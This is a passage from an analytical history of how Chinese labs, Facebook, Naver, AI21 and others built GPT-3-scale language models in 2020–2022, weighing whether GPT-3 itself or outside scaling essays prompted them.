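The Chinese government was directly involved in several of these projects. Ding and Xiao describe three state-sponsored labs that pooled money, computers and researchers from universities and companies. The government usually gave research grants through a national foundation, but pooling resources suited models that were too expensive for a single university department.

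| Lab | Founded | Main backers | Part in large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | September 2017 | Provincial government, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Helped build BaGuaLu, a very large sparse model, in 2022 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | March 2018 | Provincial government | Partner in PanGu-α; supplied chips for Titan |
| BAAI, Beijing | November 2018 | Science ministry, Beijing city government | Led Wu Dao |

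All three labs existed before GPT-3, so the government didn't create them in response to it. BAAI explicitly aimed to develop general intelligence. But the labs worked on a wide range of topics, and their founding dates are not evidence that anyone in the government had decided in 2018 to build giant language models.

State support probably helped mainly by speeding things up. Baidu could train Titan on its own V100 chips and on up to 1,920 Ascend chips at Peng Cheng, and BAAI could call on people who had worked on the national supercomputers. Companies still did much of the work. Huawei supplied the chips and software for PanGu-α, and Inspur's paper on Yuan lists only Inspur researchers. Yuan suggests that a Chinese company could come close to GPT-3's compute without state support.

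### What prompted the Chinese projects

The developers give GPT-3 most of the credit. Huawei, Inspur and Baidu all open their papers with GPT-3's achievements, and Inspur and Baidu describe their models as going further in the same direction. That alone proves little, but the models also follow GPT-3 closely in size, and PanGu-α and Yuan follow it closely in design. According to Du, BAAI's senior staff could hardly talk for five minutes at the 2021 conference without mentioning OpenAI. The copying also extended to systems that produce pictures from text. CogView appeared in May 2021, four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E.

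There is some evidence that Tsinghua started earlier. In *Super intelligence*, a set of Tsinghua University slides from after ChatGPT's release, Tang traces the group's thinking about large models to a five-year plan that began in 2019. The plan as shown includes GLM-130B and ChatGLM, which the group built in 2022 or later, so Tang must have drawn at least part of it in hindsight. On another slide, Tang credits OpenAI with leading research on general intelligence. The group may well have been interested in large models before GPT-3, as people at Baidu were, but it published nothing on GPT-3's scale before December 2020.

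The view that GPT-3 prompted labs to scale up fits the Chinese labs better than it fits Google or DeepMind. The large Chinese models came within 19 months of OpenAI's paper, from organizations whose earlier language models had been small, and the jump in size was abrupt. Baidu went from models about the size of BERT to 260 billion parameters in two steps. Some of the labs kept building large models. Tsinghua released GLM-130B, a dense model in Chinese and English, in August 2022, and Inspur continued with Yuan 2.0. Earlier interest at Baidu and perhaps at Tsinghua helps explain how the labs responded so quickly, but without GPT-3 they would probably have kept building much smaller models for some time.

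There is no sign that the English-language essays of 2020 had any influence. None of the developers mentions them when explaining why they built their models. Inspur's reference list includes OpenAI's scaling laws, the GPT-3 paper and a web post by Nvidia, but no essay about scaling. Researchers rarely cite essays in technical papers, so this is weak evidence by itself. Wu Dao 2.0's size and sparse design follow Google's Switch Transformer, which BAAI had set out to beat, though it might look like the kind of project the essayists had called for because it was meant to be ten times larger than GPT-3 and its backers spoke of general intelligence.

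OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 was a much stronger influence. The company did not offer its API in China, and Ding and Xiao found that this made people there anxious about being shut out of an important technology. A BAAI expert warned in an official video that such restrictions could amount to a "technological blockade", compared training large models to an arms race, and said BAAI had a duty to release its own models. Chinese labs could read how OpenAI had built GPT-3 but could not use it, which gave them a reason to build their own models whether or not they believed the scaling hypothesis.

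## Facebook, Naver and AI21 Labs after GPT-3

Before GPT-3 came out in May 2020, Facebook, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs had published no model close to its size. Within two years, each had announced a dense model at least as large as GPT-3. Facebook, the richest of the three, was the last to do so.

| Company | Resources | Model | Parameters | Announced | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
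|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | About $13 billion in assets | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | $34.5 million raised from investors | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | August 2021 | 14 |
| Facebook | About $39 billion in profit in 2021 | OPT-175B | 175 billion | May 2022 | 23 |

### Yann LeCun's objection

Branwen had called Facebook's AI lab "irrelevant and uninterested", and the best evidence for that comes from Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist. On October 27, 2020, LeCun wrote on Facebook that GPT-3 was "not very good" at answering questions or holding a conversation, and that other approaches did better. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) quotes him comparing attempts to make intelligent machines by scaling up language models to building "high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". He said the airplanes might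 break altitude records, but reaching the moon would take a completely different approach.

LeCun cited a study by Nabla, a medical technology firm that two of his former Facebook colleagues had helped found. Nabla tried GPT-3 on healthcare tasks, a use that OpenAI had warned against. The model could find information in long documents and handle simple appointment booking, but it lost track of details, such as a patient's 6 p.m. deadline, and gave some reckless mental health advice. These failures are good reasons to keep GPT-3 out of a clinic, but they don't show whether a larger model would make fewer such mistakes, which was the point in dispute.

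LeCun had no objection to learning from unlabeled text, as GPT-3 does. He had likened intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabeled data is the cake itself, learning from labeled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. *The Scaling Hypothesis* borrows this comparison. But LeCun doubted that making a model like GPT-3 larger would be enough, so he rejected the scaling hypothesis, though not necessarily the more modest claim that larger models do better.

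His lab had kept building larger models, so "uninterested" was too strong. Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot came out in April 2020, a month before GPT-3, in versions of up to 9.4 billion parameters. In December 2021 the lab described dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion. But the largest dense model was only slightly larger than Google's T5 from 2019, so Facebook's dense models had barely outgrown the sizes common before GPT-3.

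### OPT-175B

By then, the lab was already training a much larger dense model. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes OPT-175B as an attempt to replicate GPT-3. The researchers objected that outsiders could use such models only through paid APIs and could not examine the parameters. They copied most of GPT-3's design and settings, partly to reduce the risk of a failed run, and planned to train on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, OPT-175B therefore took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as GPT-3. *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model, gives 4.3 × 10²³. The higher figure probably includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory, as the published figures for Gopher and Yuan do.

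The team kept a 114-page logbook, which Facebook published with the model. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based partly on the logbook, reports that the team had 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for three months and that leaving them idle cost $2,500 an hour. Three months at that rate comes to $5.4 million, which is close to an outside estimate of $6 million for all the project's computing and less than Facebook earned every two hours in 2021.

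| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including tests and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

These are estimates, and the ones for GPT-3's cost are especially uncertain. Most of the saving came from newer chips.

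Facebook trained its copy of GPT-3 from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. The whole project took 78 days, so it began around October 20, 2021. That was nearly 17 months after the GPT-3 paper, which means most of the delay came before Facebook started the project.

The work was still difficult. A bug in the code that split the model's layers across chips wasted some early runs. During the main run, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system restarted itself at least 70 more times. The engineers replaced over 100 machines. At times the loss shot up instead of falling, and they had to go back to a saved copy of the model and continue with smaller adjustments.

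All this roughly doubled the length of the run. *LLaMA* (2023), which describes a later series of models from the same company, lists 809,472 chip-hours for OPT-175B, or exactly 34 days on the 992 chips the team used for the main run. The run lasted two months, so the published chip-hours leave out the lost time, and a budget based on them would have covered only about half the run.

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tests when the prompt contained no examples. An outside researcher who had counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3 later said this was probably a mistake.

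The team also, in effect, tested LeCun's complaint about conversation by comparing OPT-175B with a BlenderBot model that Facebook had fine-tuned on dialogue. Zhang and colleagues were "somewhat surprised" that OPT-175B, which had received no such training, did about as well on a set of conversations between people with assigned personalities. But BlenderBot predicted the replies better on three of the other four sets, and on all four its own replies shared more words with the human ones. LeCun was right that a smaller specialized model could still make a better chatbot. The results give less support to his airplane comparison, because OPT-175B came close without being designed for conversation.

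### Why Facebook started so late

Money and equipment don't explain the 17 months. The project was cheap for Facebook and didn't require a new data center. Terms in the team's logbooks suggest that Facebook rented the chips from Microsoft's Azure.

Software explains a little more. The team combined Nvidia's Megatron-LM with Facebook's own method for dividing a model's stored data among chips, which the lab had also used for its 2021 models. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the combination got about 17 percent more work out of each chip than Nvidia had reported on similar hardware. Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta in October 2021. In the summer of 2020 the team would have had older chips and less mature software, so 78 days would have been optimistic. But DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, and Facebook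 could probably have built a similar model by early 2021 if it had made doing so a priority.

Attitude is a plausible explanation. In 2022 Branwen found Facebook's lab puzzling because its researchers were clearly capable, the company was buying a lot of hardware, and the lab's most interesting work on audio and video already relied on scale. Branwen guessed, from outside the company, that LeCun's scoffing discouraged enthusiasts from proposing anything openly described as scaling research. LeCun did not prevent the OPT project, however. The OPT paper thanks 13 named colleagues and "many others" for supporting the project internally. LeCun is not named, but he could be among the others, so this proves little.

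Facebook also had no obvious use for such a model. It earned its money from advertising on social networks, and Zhang and colleagues thought the technology "premature for commercial deployment". Meta AI released the model under a noncommercial license and gave its parameters to approved researchers on request. The team said it built the model because other labs were keeping theirs closed, and that reason had become stronger by late 2021, when there were several closed models instead of one. As at Google, the delay is therefore better evidence of low priority than of disbelief. However, Facebook is the only one of the three companies whose most prominent scientist publicly dismissed the idea.

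GPT-3 clearly influenced OPT-175B, since the whole project was an effort to copy it. Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, also notes that Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, had previously worked at OpenAI on scaling up reinforcement learning.

### HyperCLOVA

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, introduced a new supercomputer in October 2020 and announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, so training could have started within five months of the GPT-3 paper. Naver may have ordered the machine before GPT-3 appeared, since large computers take time to buy and install. If so, it already wanted much more computing power for AI, though not necessarily for a model like HyperCLOVA.

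*What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), a paper from Naver's AI and search divisions, calls the company's HyperCLOVA model a Korean variant of OpenAI's GPT-3. Naver wanted to know how well the method worked in a language other than English, and it also had products in mind. The paper describes three applications inside the company and HyperCLOVA Studio, a tool that lets people without machine-learning expertise build prototypes by writing prompts.

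Estimates of the compute behind the 204-billion-parameter version differ by a factor of nine. A public database of large models lists 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, without a source. Two rough calculations by an outside researcher came to about 5 × 10²³. Turning the 6ND rule around shows how much text each figure implies:

5.4 × 10²² / (6 × 204 billion) ≈ 44 billion tokens

5 × 10²³ / (6 × 204 billion) ≈ 410 billion tokens

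Naver had collected 560 billion tokens, enough for either estimate. The lower estimate would mean that it trained its largest model on less than a tenth of that text, which would be odd for a company that had just installed a supercomputer. But Huawei left most of its text unused when it trained PanGu-α, so the lower estimate is still possible. HyperCLOVA used more compute than GPT-3 and about as much as Gopher if the higher estimate is right, but if the lower one is right, it used a sixth as much as GPT-3 and was mainly a record for Korean-language models.

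Naver's published test results don't settle whether it caught up with OpenAI in a year, because the paper covers only versions with up to 82 billion parameters. HyperCLOVA is good evidence that Naver moved quickly and was willing to spend, but weaker evidence that it caught up.

### Jurassic-1

AI21 Labs took the greatest financial risk of the three. It probably finished training the largest version of Jurassic-1 around June 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper, and announced it that August. DeepMind's 2022 paper on Chinchilla lists Jurassic-1 as trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives

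6 × 178 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

AI21's model used almost exactly as much compute as GPT-3. AI21 hasn't said what the model cost. If the computing cost the same $6 million as Facebook's, it would have used about a sixth of the $34.5 million AI21 had reportedly raised by then. AI21 may well have paid more, because it was a startup renting chips several months earlier.

Like OpenAI, AI21 kept the model's weights private and offered access through an API. Having 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3 would have made almost no difference to the model's performance, but it let AI21 advertise a larger model. AI21 was copying OpenAI's business as well as GPT-3, and needed a comparable product before the market became crowded.

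Branwen compared OpenAI to a startup that bets everything on one idea. The comparison fits AI21 better, since OpenAI had Microsoft's backing. But by 2021 AI21's bet was safer than OpenAI's had been, because GPT-3 had already shown that the method worked.

### Who could not build one

The order in which the three companies finished supports Branwen's view that conviction could matter more than money. AI21 had far less money than Facebook but finished about half a year earlier. With only three companies, however, other differences could explain the order. Naver and AI21 had products to sell and may have seen an advantage in being early, while Facebook could wait for chips and software to improve. Waiting helped Facebook use less electricity. *BLOOM* (2022) lists 324 megawatt-hours for OPT-175B and 1,287 for GPT-3.

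Groups that believed in scaling but had little money achieved much less. EleutherAI, an independent collective of volunteer researchers, set out to replicate GPT-3 and release it publicly. They first trained models on chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but the allowance was too small for a model of GPT-3's size. The cloud company CoreWeave then gave them free use of its chips because it wanted to test its new hardware. In January 2022 they finished GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters and took about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, 30 percent of GPT-3's compute. Two people had done most of the work. Facebook became interested in building a full replica later than EleutherAI did, but built one in 78 days.

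Free software made it easier for all these groups to train large models. AI21, EleutherAI and the developers of BLOOM used both Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and Facebook used Megatron-LM. Sid Black, who did more than anyone else to train GPT-NeoX-20B, told an outside researcher that the two tools were frustrating and slow to work with, but that Megatron-LM was "really fast" and he was glad to have them. The software saved each group months of programming, but they still had to obtain chips, and Facebook's restarts show how much skilled work remained.

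An open collaboration outside the big companies needed public computing resources to build BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. The AI company Hugging Face started the project, and French state research agencies contributed about €3 million worth of time on a national supercomputer. By September 2022, more than two years after the GPT-3 paper, an outside survey found only 13 models on GPT-3's scale, including GPT-3. None came from a university working alone, an independent group or a very small company.

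Branwen's argument was about labs that already had the chips and the staff, so EleutherAI's difficulties don't refute it. But they do limit how many organizations an essay in favor of scaling could have turned into competitors. At most, readers at a few dozen companies and state-backed labs could have acted on it.

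## Whether GPT-3 or outside essays moved the labs

When OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, no other lab had announced a language model trained with as much compute. Two years later, DeepMind, Google, AI21, Facebook, and Microsoft together with Nvidia had matched or passed GPT-3's compute, and Naver and Baidu may have. The table lists their models and the main earlier ones, in rough order of training. A dash means the date is unknown.

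| Lab | Model | Work began | Trained | Published | Type | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Megatron-LM | – | 2019 | September 2019 | Dense | 0.02 |
| Google | T5 | – | September 2019 | October 2019 | Dense | 0.13 |
| Google | Meena | Around 2018 | December 2019 | January 2020 | Dense | 0.36 |
| Microsoft | Turing-NLG | – | By February 2020 | February 2020 | Dense | 0.05 |
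| Google | GShard | – | April 2020 | June 2020 | Sparse | 0.04 |
| Google | Switch Transformer | – | October 2020 | January 2021 | Sparse | 0.26 |
| DeepMind | Gopher | Late 2019 | November–December 2020 | December 2021 | Dense | 1.6 |
| Huawei | PanGu-α | – | December 2020 or later | April 2021 | Dense | 0.16 |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA | – | October 2020 or later | May 2021 | Dense | 0.17 to 1.6 |
| BAAI | Wu Dao 2.0 | – | By June 2021 | June 2021 | Sparse | Unknown |
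| AI21 | Jurassic-1 | – | Until about June 2021 | August 2021 | Dense | 1.0 |
| Google | LaMDA | Continued from Meena | By September 2021 | January 2022 | Dense | 1.1 |
| Microsoft, Nvidia | MT-NLG | – | 2021 | October 2021 | Dense | 2.7 |
| Inspur | Yuan 1.0 | – | By October 2021 | October 2021 | Dense | 0.85 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | – | Unfinished in December 2021 | December 2021 | Dense | Unknown |
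| Facebook | OPT-175B | October 2021 | November 2021–January 2022 | May 2022 | Dense | 1.0 |
| Google | PaLM | – | By early 2022 | April 2022 | Dense | 8 |

The five models that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft trained before the GPT-3 paper together used about 60 percent as much compute as GPT-3, and Meena accounts for more than half of that.

After the GPT-3 paper, seven labs built models with between 175 billion and 280 billion parameters (Gopher, PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1, Yuan 1.0, Titan and OPT-175B). The largest dense model before GPT-3 had 17 billion. Labs that were only extending their own earlier work would probably not have made the same tenfold jump at about the same time. Similar budgets and OpenAI's scaling laws may explain part of the convergence, but GPT-3 also gave other labs a parameter count to surpass.

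The labs differ most in what they were doing before GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had people working on large language models, while Facebook did not start its copy of GPT-3 until 17 months after the paper was published.

### How the three explanations fit

If the labs were already committed to scaling, that would explain why Google and DeepMind had teams, chips and software ready, and why Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, a month after Kevin Scott's worried email. But it does not explain how much compute they used. Google used less for the Switch Transformer than for Meena ten months earlier, and the compute for Microsoft's own models rose more than fiftyfold in one step after GPT-3.

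GPT-3's influence explains those jumps and nearly everything about the large models from Facebook, Naver, AI21 and the Chinese companies. These companies trained their models after the GPT-3 paper, mostly aimed for GPT-3's size, and often presented them as versions of GPT-3 or improvements on it. At DeepMind and Google, GPT-3 explains the size of the later models but not why the work began.

Outside commentary explains the labs' projects least well, because Jones and Branwen were writing about models far larger than GPT-3. Only PaLM used more than three times GPT-3's compute, and it came almost two years after GPT-3. But the dates can't rule out any influence, and an essay could have slightly encouraged a project that had other causes.

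Facebook and Amazon offer some limited support for Branwen's original claim that rivals with the means to copy GPT-3 lacked the conviction. Facebook had one of the world's richest AI labs, but at the end of 2021 it still had no finished dense model of GPT-3's size. Jones had named Amazon among the companies that could afford a billion-dollar model, but none of the 13 models an outside survey counted by September 2022 came from Amazon.

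### How early GPT-3 arrived

That survey was part of a larger study from late 2022, by the same researcher who heard from DeepMind's Geoffrey Irving and Google's Iulia Turc about their labs. The study combines nine detailed case histories, a database of costs and dates, and correspondence with people who trained the models. Its introduction, *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, defines a "GPT-3-like model" as a dense model trained with at least 10²³ FLOP and enough text to roughly follow the scaling laws. Meena meets the compute threshold but isn't on the study's list, probably because training with 164 passes over the same text is far from optimal under the scaling laws. Google therefore looks later under this definition than it would under the compute threshold alone.

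The study also covers multiple discovery, in which two groups reach the same result independently, often because both are building on the same earlier work. If another lab was about to build a model like GPT-3 anyway, OpenAI's paper changed little. To judge whether that was so, the study averages the results of three methods to estimate when an expert asked just before May 2020 would have expected such a model to appear.

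| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date when the average trend in training compute reaches GPT-3's level | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| Date when the trend reaches a tenth of that level | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| Opinion of one researcher | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The study estimates a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 5 and 17 months.

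The estimate of June 2022 comes from a trend line through the training compute of many AI systems over time. It is probably too late, because the line describes average systems and GPT-3 was the most expensive of its day. The estimate of July 2020 corrects for this by allowing for a model that used ten times the compute on the trend line, which was fairly common. Meena, for example, used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP when the trend stood at about 10²². The correction is reasonable, but the author chose the factor of ten by looking at the chart.

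The remaining estimate comes from an unnamed researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab and thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". This opinion is about GPT-3's effect on other labs, not about when anyone had expected GPT-3. The study acknowledges this and gives the opinion the least weight, but later uses GPT-3's unexpectedness as evidence that it influenced other labs, so a small part of the argument is circular.

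The interval is too narrow. The study's author points out that two of the methods use the same data, so their errors are related. More importantly, the methods disagree by up to 23 months, while the interval is only 12 months wide. Averaging gives such a narrow range only if each method is roughly right and their errors partly cancel out. If instead only one method is right, and the weights are each method's chance of being that one, the 90 percent range runs from about 6 months late to 31 months early, using the study's error of ten months either way for each method. GPT-3 probably did come earlier than people expected, but the 11-month figure is little more than a midpoint between conflicting estimates.

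The study's explanation for GPT-3's early arrival is more convincing than the date it gives. The explanation is that OpenAI was willing and able to pay for more compute, and the author thinks willingness mattered most, especially in comparison with Google. Google's Meena model is evidence for this, since Google could have trained a larger model by running the same chips for longer.

### How much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google

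The same author guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up language-model scaling at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. This judgment is based partly on how surprising GPT-3 was and how much attention it received, and partly on Irving's remark that it added "an organizational push".

If the guess is right, without GPT-3 DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 instead of December 2020, and Google would have announced PaLM around October 2022. At the low end of the interval, GPT-3 hardly mattered, while at the high end, Gopher would have been finished in mid-2022 without it. The effect probably also differed between the two labs, because DeepMind already had a team that wanted a large model but a chief executive who doubted the approach, while Google was dividing its compute among several projects with different goals.

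The study could not determine what caused the speed-up. People at DeepMind and Google might have heard about GPT-3 before the paper, learned from the paper, or responded to the publicity that followed. Irving did not say which of these helped.

Google and DeepMind could plausibly have known about GPT-3 before it was made public. Researchers at rival labs know one another, and news of unfinished projects sometimes gets out. Early in 2020, for example, a journalist's sources described a secret OpenAI project to train a system on images and text, 11 months before the company announced its picture generator DALL-E. If Google or DeepMind learned about GPT-3 this way, public essays had no part in their first reaction. Essays could have played a small part if the labs were reacting mainly to publicity.

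### Which lab paid the most attention

The study ranks OpenAI above DeepMind, and DeepMind above Google, by how much attention they were paying to language-model scaling. The ranking depends mainly on speed. DeepMind surpassed GPT-3 in seven months, while the author estimates that Google took about 18 months, with PaLM. Since Google had the resources, the author concludes that it was slower mostly because people there found scaling language models relatively uninteresting.

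Ranking DeepMind ahead of Google is plausible for the second half of 2020, when DeepMind trained Gopher and Google trained the Switch Transformer, which cost much less to train. It would have been wrong a year earlier. In December 2019 Google was training Meena, while DeepMind had only recently begun working on large language models and its chief executive still thought OpenAI's approach was a dead end.

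Speed is also an indirect measure of attention, because a lab can follow a line of research closely and still decide that it has better uses for its chips. The author says in a footnote that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind may have been about equally aware of what scaling could do, and that OpenAI was more willing to bet on it. The same could be true of some people at Google, where Noam Shazeer had proposed a 100-billion-parameter model in 2018. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how committed each lab was to scaling than of how well it understood it.

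By late 2022, the author thought Google might be putting more resources into scaling language models than either of the other two labs, because PaLM was the most expensive language model publicly known. Like Branwen's October 2020 survey of the field, this comparison leaves out unannounced models.

One of the study's conclusions partly supports the worry about essays. Its author argues that attention matters as much as publication in spreading a technology, since a result can be public for months before most people see its importance. A lab that wants to slow its rivals should therefore consider publicity as well as what it publishes. If that is right, a persuasive outsider could in principle do some harm even by repeating what is already published.

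### The paper and the demonstrations

The best record of when people noticed GPT-3 is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and then deliberately published "just a really big, dull paper". It was full of graphs and analysis, and gave little prominence to examples of GPT-3's writing. OpenAI had introduced GPT-2 with a blog post, but it left the researchers to announce GPT-3 on Twitter.

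This caution came from worry about artificial general intelligence. The employee did not think the delay had achieved much, because it lasted only months and the team feared that a competitor would publish first. That fear is also evidence about the other labs, since it means someone inside OpenAI thought in early 2020 that a rival might be close to a similar result.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publicize GPT-3, because it was about to sell access to the model. The API had begun as an internal tool that let employees try the company's larger models. OpenAI turned it into a product partly to show Microsoft, which had just invested $1 billion, that the company could make money.

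Shevlane downloaded about 63,000 tweets from July 12 to July 22, 2020 that mentioned GPT-3. There were almost none at the start of that period, but by about July 20 people were posting some 900 every three hours, not counting retweets. Google searches for "GPT-3" peaked for the year that same week, nearly two months after the paper and more than five weeks after OpenAI announced the API. The tweets that got the most response were from early users who showed GPT-3 writing working software.

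These figures measure the public's attention, not that of the people who allocate chips at Google or DeepMind. Specialists could read the paper in May, and it gave them all the technical information they needed. But many of them were unimpressed at first, and the demonstrations seem to have changed some minds. One researcher tweeted that they had been fairly confident that language models were not the fastest route to general intelligence, but no longer were. Demis Hassabis likewise says that GPT-3's answers persuaded him, not its scores. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, by the end of the year the paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were explaining that they had expected its results all along.

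Interest in GPT-3 was also strong in China and South Korea, where Huawei, Baidu, Inspur and Naver soon built their own versions. In 2020, searches for GPT-3 made up a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country. South Korea came second, at about a third of China's share, and the United States was 17th. The comparison is only suggestive, because few people in China use Google and those who do are not typical.

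### Researchers who thought the paper was the danger

Some researchers who worried about AI thought information about scaling was dangerous, but they blamed OpenAI's papers. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most people had considered scaling "a very silly thing to do", and that this had usefully slowed progress. He thought publishing GPT-3 might have been one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. He said 99.9 percent of the damage was done when the paper came out, because the damage came from the evidence that scaling worked, not from the model itself.

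Leahy was then helping to lead EleutherAI's attempt to build an open copy of GPT-3, because he thought researchers needed to study such models before more dangerous ones arrived. Even so, he shows how OpenAI's results could lead someone to build a large model without believing that doing so was good for the world.

People at OpenAI had considered this danger. According to Shevlane, the company delayed the scaling-laws papers as well as the GPT-3 paper. Another employee said staff had discussed whether publishing would encourage companies and governments to buy more computing power and speed up a race. Arguments for publishing included making AI research more rigorous, and the employee noted that researchers also had a career interest in it. These discussions were often too abstract to settle.

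Shevlane points out that selling access through an API did nothing about this problem, because it gave OpenAI no control over what other labs did with the idea, and compares this to the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Jones's post and Branwen's comment appeared within about two weeks of the July peak in attention to GPT-3. Both were reactions to the model, and their readers could already see what it did. An executive who took up scaling in August 2020 might have read one of them, but had probably also seen the demonstrations or heard about them from colleagues.

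### How Jones and Branwen changed their views

Jones's reassessment nine months later is the closest thing to a test of whether the essays could persuade people with money. Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that reality had fallen well short of the fears in it. Jones had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 roughly as strongly as Jones had, but that reaction turned out to be unusual. Jones knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3, even among people who seemed likely to.

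Jones still believed that labs could run far larger projects, but had found that "convincing the people with those budgets" was much harder than expected, and added, "I am not unhappy about this." Jones had no inside knowledge of the labs' decisions, and DeepMind had secretly finished Gopher by then. But Gopher used only 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, which fell far short of the predicted hundredfold increase.

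In the same comment, Jones saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger within 18 months. PaLM came close, with eight times GPT-3's compute, about 20 months after the original post. Jones's revised forecast was therefore much better than the first.

Branwen's views changed as the labs published more. In 2022, after PaLM, he wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020" and that both employed enthusiastic advocates of it. He thought DeepMind had changed fairly quickly and Google Brain somewhat more slowly, despite Jeff Dean's long enthusiasm for large networks. He did not know enough about either lab to say whether it had fully accepted the scaling hypothesis.

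Branwen added that he hadn't really expected anything else, since impressive results had kept coming after GPT-3. This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 view that OpenAI's rivals were too stubborn to change course in time. His explanation for the change is more useful than his memory of his prediction. He credited the results and did not suggest that his writing had made any difference.

He also came to think that management was the larger problem holding the labs back, because DeepMind and Google seemed unable to release products and their researchers kept leaving for startups. This explanation fits what happened to Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer much better than his earlier theory that Google was not interested in scaling.

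*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from the same period, says that DeepMind and Google Brain were "prioritizing scaling", but that most deep-learning researchers still had no interest in it and many were hostile. Both statements can be true, because a few managers can redirect a lab's computers without persuading the whole field. Branwen had not noticed his essay converting large numbers of researchers by then.

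In 2022, Branwen predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. He has since called this his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT's success frightened the companies into dropping much of their caution. Branwen later wrote that Google's chief executive then ordered DeepMind and Google Brain to merge and concentrate on building a rival, Gemini. Google had known the case for larger models for years, but language models became this urgent only because of a competitor's popular product.

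### Whether an essay could have helped people inside the labs

A more careful version of the worry is that an outside essay could have helped people at Google who already understood scaling to get funding. Large companies often employ people who know what they want to do but can't get the money for it. An essay could help them by making the case in plain language, comparing the cost with the company's budget, and warning that a rival was ahead. It would also come from someone with no stake in the decision. Such an essay might speed up a project without leaving any trace in the lab's papers.

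Several people at the labs could have used that kind of help, including Shazeer at Google, Irving at DeepMind and whoever had to win support for OPT-175B at Facebook.

In a discussion among AI safety researchers in late 2022, one participant expected that the "media firestorm around GPT-3" had made it significantly easier to get money and support for PaLM within Google Brain. Another wouldn't have been surprised by this but thought it might already be too late for publicity about language models to make much difference. Neither gave evidence, but the suggestion is plausible and fits the timing of PaLM and the sharp increase in Google's compute. However, it concerns press coverage of a working system, which reached far more people than any essay about language models did.

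Labs sometimes pay attention to essays. Google's T5 team cited Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" only months after he published it online. But Sutton was a leading AI researcher, and the team tested his argument rather than trusting it. Branwen was pseudonymous and had much less standing in the field, so a manager would have had less reason to take his word for it.

The advocates also had good arguments of their own, such as Shazeer's cost calculation and Scott's measurements of Google's products. A company can check these more easily than a prediction about general intelligence. Branwen's essay would have been awkward to forward at DeepMind, because he called the lab's leaders hidebound and philosophically wrong. He also tied the case for large models to general intelligence, whereas Irving needed them for safety research.

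DeepMind researcher Samuel Albanie writes in *Reflections on 2025* (2025) that nobody adopts the "Compute Theory of Everything", a belief in scaling, just by "hearing others discuss it". They have to be shocked by what scale can do in a field they know too well to be easily impressed. This happened to Albanie in early 2021, when he was working on computer vision at Oxford. He had spent months designing network structures, and he was convinced when a simpler system trained with far more compute did better.

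Albanie then discovered that the argument was almost 50 years old. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in an essay that AI was making disappointing progress mainly because its computers were too weak. He calculated that the best machine available to researchers at Stanford was more than a million times slower than the human optic nerve. The essay did not persuade the field to put computing power first. Essays by Moravec, Sutton and Branwen had been available for years, but by Albanie's account many senior engineers did not accept the argument until 2025, when AI systems began to do parts of the engineers' work.

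This is one person's impression of engineers, from a humorous essay written long after the events. Executives may be easier to persuade with an essay, because they know less about the technical objections and more about the danger of falling behind a competitor. But Scott and Hassabis, whose reasons are on record, also responded to results.

Some people at the labs very probably read Branwen or Jones, and some may have found them convincing. Someone who used an essay's argument in a budget meeting would have had little reason to mention it in public, so the essays could have influenced the labs without leaving any public evidence.

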